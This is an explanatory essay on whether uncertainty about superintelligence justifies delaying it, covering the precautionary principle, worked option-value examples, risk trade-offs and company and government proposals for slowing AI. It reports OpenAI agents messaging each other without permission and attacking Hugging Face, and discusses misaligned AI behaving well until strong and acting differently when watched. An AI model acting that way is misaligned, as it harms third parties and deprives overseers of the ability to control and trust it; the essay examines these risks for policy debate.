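| Nobody can predict anything useful about the world after superintelligence | As AI gets more capable, forecasts of every kind get worse, including forecasts of averages and outcomes | Some kinds of forecast stay accurate from one generation of AI to the next |
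| A superintelligence could do almost anything | AI keeps doing things that experts had given specific reasons to think impossible | More capable AI keeps stopping at limits that experts had named in advance |
| A dangerous AI will behave well until it is strong | Models behave worse when they think nobody is watching, and the difference grows with capability | The difference shrinks with capability, even in tests that reliably catch models which researchers have trained to deceive |
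| Training produces goals that nobody can predict | Models with similar training and similar test results do very different things in new situations | Researchers correctly predict what new models will do in unfamiliar situations, including ones where disobedience would pay |
| Developers can keep AI safe by finding and fixing problems as they arise | Serious failures become rarer with each generation, and fixes keep working | Serious failures become more common or more harmful in spite of the fixes |

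None of these observations would be decisive, because Yudkowsky and Soares think the crucial change comes when an AI is able to defeat humanity. They argue that people can test their ideas only before that point, and that the ideas then have to work the first time.

Barnett and colleagues doubt there is such a sharp line. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either. AIs may likewise spend years able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and during that time people could observe problems and correct them. If so, the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares should also imply that, during those years, some AIs with goals of their own will start to disobey when they can gain something by it.

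An AI with unintended goals, if it were patient enough, would wait until it could not lose, and people would learn almost nothing from its good behaviour in the meantime. But not every such AI will be patient or good at judging its chances, and overseers can learn most from the ones that act too early.

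## Does unpredictability justify caution?

Companies are already building more capable systems, so overseers have to act before the two sides agree about what a superintelligence would do. Many people think the disagreement is itself a reason to hold back. Their argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can predict how a superintelligence would behave, or put a limit on the harm it might do.
2. Some of that harm, such as human extinction, would be permanent.
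3. When an action might do unlimited and permanent harm, people should put it off until they know more.
4. So people should put off building a superintelligence.

Step 3 is a version of the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Under the mild form that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In 1998 a group of scientists and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. Step 3 requires people not to build until somebody has shown that building is safe enough, so it needs something like the Wingspread version.

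### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found a reason for caution that applies even to people who don't mind taking risks. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley to make a reservoir. If it waits a year, it can still flood the valley, but once it has done so it can't restore what was there. If it may learn something in the meantime that would change its mind, keeping the choice open has a value, which economists call option value.

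The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Suppose (the figures are invented) that building it has a 90% chance of producing a benefit worth 100 and a 10% chance of a permanent disaster worth −1,000:

expected value of building now = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

Never building it is worth 0, which is better than building it now. People could also wait and study the problem, which subtracts 5 from the value of the outcome. If they learn for certain which case they are in, they build only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85. If they learn nothing, building still looks worse than not building, so they don't build, and waiting is worth −5.

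Real research would fall in between. The table assumes that the study gives the right answer equally often in both cases, and that people build only if a "safe" verdict makes building worthwhile.

| How often the study is right | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | −5 |
| 60% | 9 |
| 80% | 47 |
| 100% | 85 |

On these figures, a study is worth waiting for if it is right more than about 55% of the time and could find either danger or no danger. If the researchers would report danger whatever they found, people would never build, and the study would waste 5. Lawfare quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly saying that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough that it could also find "a lack of danger".

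Waiting can be the best choice even for an optimist. If the chance of disaster is only 5%, building now is worth 45, but waiting for a reliable answer is worth 90.

This argument depends on the disaster being permanent. If people could switch off a bad superintelligence after losing only 20, building now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, slightly more than waiting for a perfect study. Building it would also be the quickest way to find out whether it was bad.

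The example also treats the 10% chance of disaster as fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues instead that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, waiting can be valuable even if nobody learns which case holds. Suppose developers used the wait to improve their methods and cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 1%. Waiting would then be worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 84, almost as much as with the perfect study.

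### If waiting teaches nothing

The event horizon thesis gives no reason to wait, even though it is the most extreme claim about unpredictability. If it is true, people are in the top row of the table. Nobody can predict anything useful about the world after superintelligence, so people will know no more after ten years of study than they do now, and the delay has drawbacks but no benefits. Nor can they improve their methods, because they can't tell which methods would lead to a better result.

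Bostrom objected in Hanson's 1998 symposium that scepticism about prediction leaves people with no reason to try to steer events. Damien Broderick, another contributor, worried that people would put off analysing the subject because it seemed too frightening or too silly, and so lose their chance to influence it.

The thesis doesn't support a permanent ban, which a believer might propose instead of a delay, because the case for a ban depends on the chance of disaster. In the example, never building beats building now only because that chance is 10%. At 9%, building is worth 1, and a ban is a mistake. Somebody who knew nothing about the outcome couldn't say whether the chance was high enough to justify a ban.

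The maximin rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of building a superintelligence is scored at −1,000 and the worst outcome of never building one at 0, maximin favours a ban. But the 0 is itself a prediction about what could happen without a superintelligence. If people who never build one might die out in an engineered pandemic that it would have prevented, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin favours neither.

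The argument for delay is much stronger with a more modest first premise. Overseers may be unable to predict a superintelligence's goals with today's tools and still have good reason to think that research would help. Most people now calling for delay believe roughly this.

### Risks on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. A country that closes its nuclear power stations for fear of an accident may burn more coal instead, and coal smoke kills people. The principle therefore forbids both keeping the stations open and closing them. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice some risks, often the new ones, and ignore others.

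Delaying AI has risks too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If a superintelligence could eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean around six million deaths that it could have prevented. And if nobody can put a limit on the harm it might do, the same is probably true of the benefits.

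Advocates of delay can answer that a cure that arrives five years late still helps everyone who lives to see it, while extinction prevents every later benefit as well. This is a good answer, but it doesn't help the people who would die during those five years. Sunstein objects to considering only one set of risks. He accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which people may reasonably guard against the worst case when they can't assign it a probability, as long as they also consider the downsides of the precautions.

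Another objection is that a large enough loss can dominate any decision, however unlikely the loss is. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify almost any precaution against almost anything. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his example, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if the victim refuses. The victim shouldn't pay, even without being certain that the mugger is lying.

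"We can't rule it out" is therefore a poor argument for stopping AI research, and one could equally say that we can't rule out a superintelligence saving us from an asteroid. But many people who are worried give much higher odds. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. A risk that large can't be dismissed as a Pascal's mugging, any more than an engineer's estimate that a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing could be. Hubinger may be badly wrong, but a critic would have to show that from the evidence.

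Hanson objected in 2023 that most fear of AI is fear of the future in general. Given enough time, human descendants would probably also become far more capable than us and come to hold values that we would find strange or repellent. He asks why, if we accept this in human descendants, it is so much worse in machines.

Part of the answer is that a change over many generations doesn't kill the people alive when it starts, and each generation can object to what the next one is doing. A superintelligence might kill people alive when it arrives, and might not let anyone object. But Hanson's comparison is useful for separating two worries. The fear of being killed by an AI is a reason to want safety research, but such research won't help with the worry that the world of 2200 will be unrecognizable, because that could happen even if every AI did what its makers intended.

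### Resilience and iteration

Some critics accept that AI is unpredictable but draw the opposite conclusion about what to do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. They don't think anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They would rather make society better able to absorb many kinds of shocks, including by strengthening computer security and pandemic defences, which would help whether an attack came from an AI, a criminal or a foreign government. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure.

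Resilience suits an unpredictable danger because people don't have to know in advance what form it will take. But they can recover only if they survive and remain in control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI would suddenly gain enough power to prevent recovery, because organizations adopt new technology slowly and can decide how much to entrust to it. They also want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty. People who want to slow AI development support such research too, but disagree with them about whether development can safely continue in the meantime.

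Barnett and colleagues trust iteration, which means releasing a product, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it in the next version. Cars, planes and electricity became much safer this way. They say language models have too, and that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent than the last. The enhanced people might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but there would be many generations before then to notice problems.

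This is a good objection to anyone who assumes a sudden jump. However, the genetic engineers would have twenty years or more to study each generation before it had children, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Aircraft engineers can also learn from a crash because it leaves most people unharmed. In the worked example, iteration corresponds to the version in which people lose only 20 and can then switch the system off. Building at once was the best policy in that version.

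The attack on Hugging Face came eight months after Barnett and colleagues published their essay. They could describe it as iteration at work, since nobody was hurt and OpenAI later strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done, and a more capable system could do a great deal in that time. Iteration relies on developers finding problems before they become permanent, and the attack is evidence that they don't always find them quickly.

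### Calls to stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton signed the statement. It does not rely on the event horizon thesis, because it assumes that scientists could one day know enough to lift the ban.

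MIRI also wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but it argues from a confident prediction of human extinction, not from uncertainty about the outcome.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, appeal more directly to ignorance about the technology. According to CBS News, Sanders said in September 2026 that the leaders of the major AI companies admit that they don't fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. Both admissions are evidence that building superintelligence now would be reckless, but they are weaker grounds for a permanent ban, which would remain in force even if people came to understand the technology well.

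### Calls to slow down

The companies themselves propose delay, mostly because of uncertainty that research might reduce. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", because nobody can explain how models generalize and his company's main tool for monitoring their reasoning is becoming less reliable. He wants developers to build safety cases for more capable systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power regulators already rely on them. He also wants mandatory safety standards that companies must meet before developing their systems further, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

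A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof, as the Wingspread scientists wanted. The developer has to show that a system is not dangerous, rather than a critic having to show that it is. Requiring a safety case makes sense only if a convincing one is possible. If a superintelligence were unpredictable in principle, nobody could write one, and the requirement would amount to a ban.

In November Pachocki made a more specific proposal. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's models predict text, measured by log-perplexity, the loss that scaling laws describe. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics and computer security. Pachocki stresses that nobody could predict that these abilities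 would appear at these scores.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

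This is the clearest use of unpredictability as an argument for caution, and it works because the unpredictability is only partial. Developers can measure the loss and have learned that surprises tend to come as it falls, so they can stop at a chosen point without knowing what the next surprise would be. But a limit on perplexity alone would miss some large gains in capability. Mint's *Explained* notes Pachocki's own warning that letting a model reason before it answers makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity at all. Companies also measure perplexity on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare.

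OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The reason, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI would raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each threshold.

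This reason is the closest to the old worry about minds too far above ours, and it has the least evidence to support it. People sometimes control things they don't understand. For example, an amateur who can't follow Deep Blue's reasoning can still unplug it. OpenAI says only that such a system "may" be beyond control, which is hard to dispute but doesn't help decide where to set the limit.

Amodei relies more on particular evidence. In September he argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of them might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over a large part of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both reasons can be checked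 against later events. His case would be weaker if AI progress slowed by itself or if later agents reliably stayed within their limits.

He also explains that he didn't support calls for a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would have done with the time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the worked example, the study was once close to a coin toss and is now much more accurate.

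By that reasoning, researchers would learn even more from next year's models, so there would always be a case for postponing a slowdown. But the models also become more dangerous, which limits how long it makes sense to wait. The best time to slow down is when models are capable enough to show the problems that matter and still weak enough for people to survive the mistakes. Nobody knows exactly when that is, but evidence can help answer the question.

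### How much delay, and who can check?

Amodei opposes a full stop, and in his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why he expects Anthropic would realize in time if it were wrong. The complaint matters because a delay has option value only if some discovery would change the decision. It would help if Anthropic said in advance which discoveries would make it stop.

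The proposed delays are short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei wants a law that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. For now Anthropic will wait 14 days, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages without permission for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, so 14 days may not be long enough to find even existing problems.

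It is also hard to know what the company would otherwise have done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month to investors before its shares went on sale in November. The article describes the warnings as a familiar kind of marketing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Amodei may still be right about the danger, since a company can profit from a true warning. But these doubts show why he wants outside evaluators working inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun to let them in, though Mowshowitz says the access so far falls short of the promise.

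### Those who refuse to slow down

Most of the people who refuse to slow down argue that somebody else will build superintelligence, not that it will be easy to predict. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

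Suppose the worked example involved two rival countries, each able to build a superintelligence. A disaster would hit both, whoever caused it, but only a country that builds gets the benefit. Each country's expected payoff is 85 if both wait for the perfect study and −10 if both build now. A country that waits while the other builds still faces the 10% chance of disaster, gets no benefit and has paid for the study, so its expected payoff is −105.

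On these figures, each country should wait if it trusts the other to wait, and build if it doesn't. Neither has anything to gain by cheating, so inspections could be enough to make an agreement hold. But Trump's remark suggests different figures. If being the only one to build were worth 250 instead of 100, a country could expect 125 by building while its rival waited, which is more than it would get by waiting too. Both would then be tempted to cheat, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

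Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. This is also Sunstein's point, since a delay removes some dangers but leaves others in place. Pachocki warns that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness, and he still favours slowing down.

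Elon Musk backed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who want to misuse a model, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.
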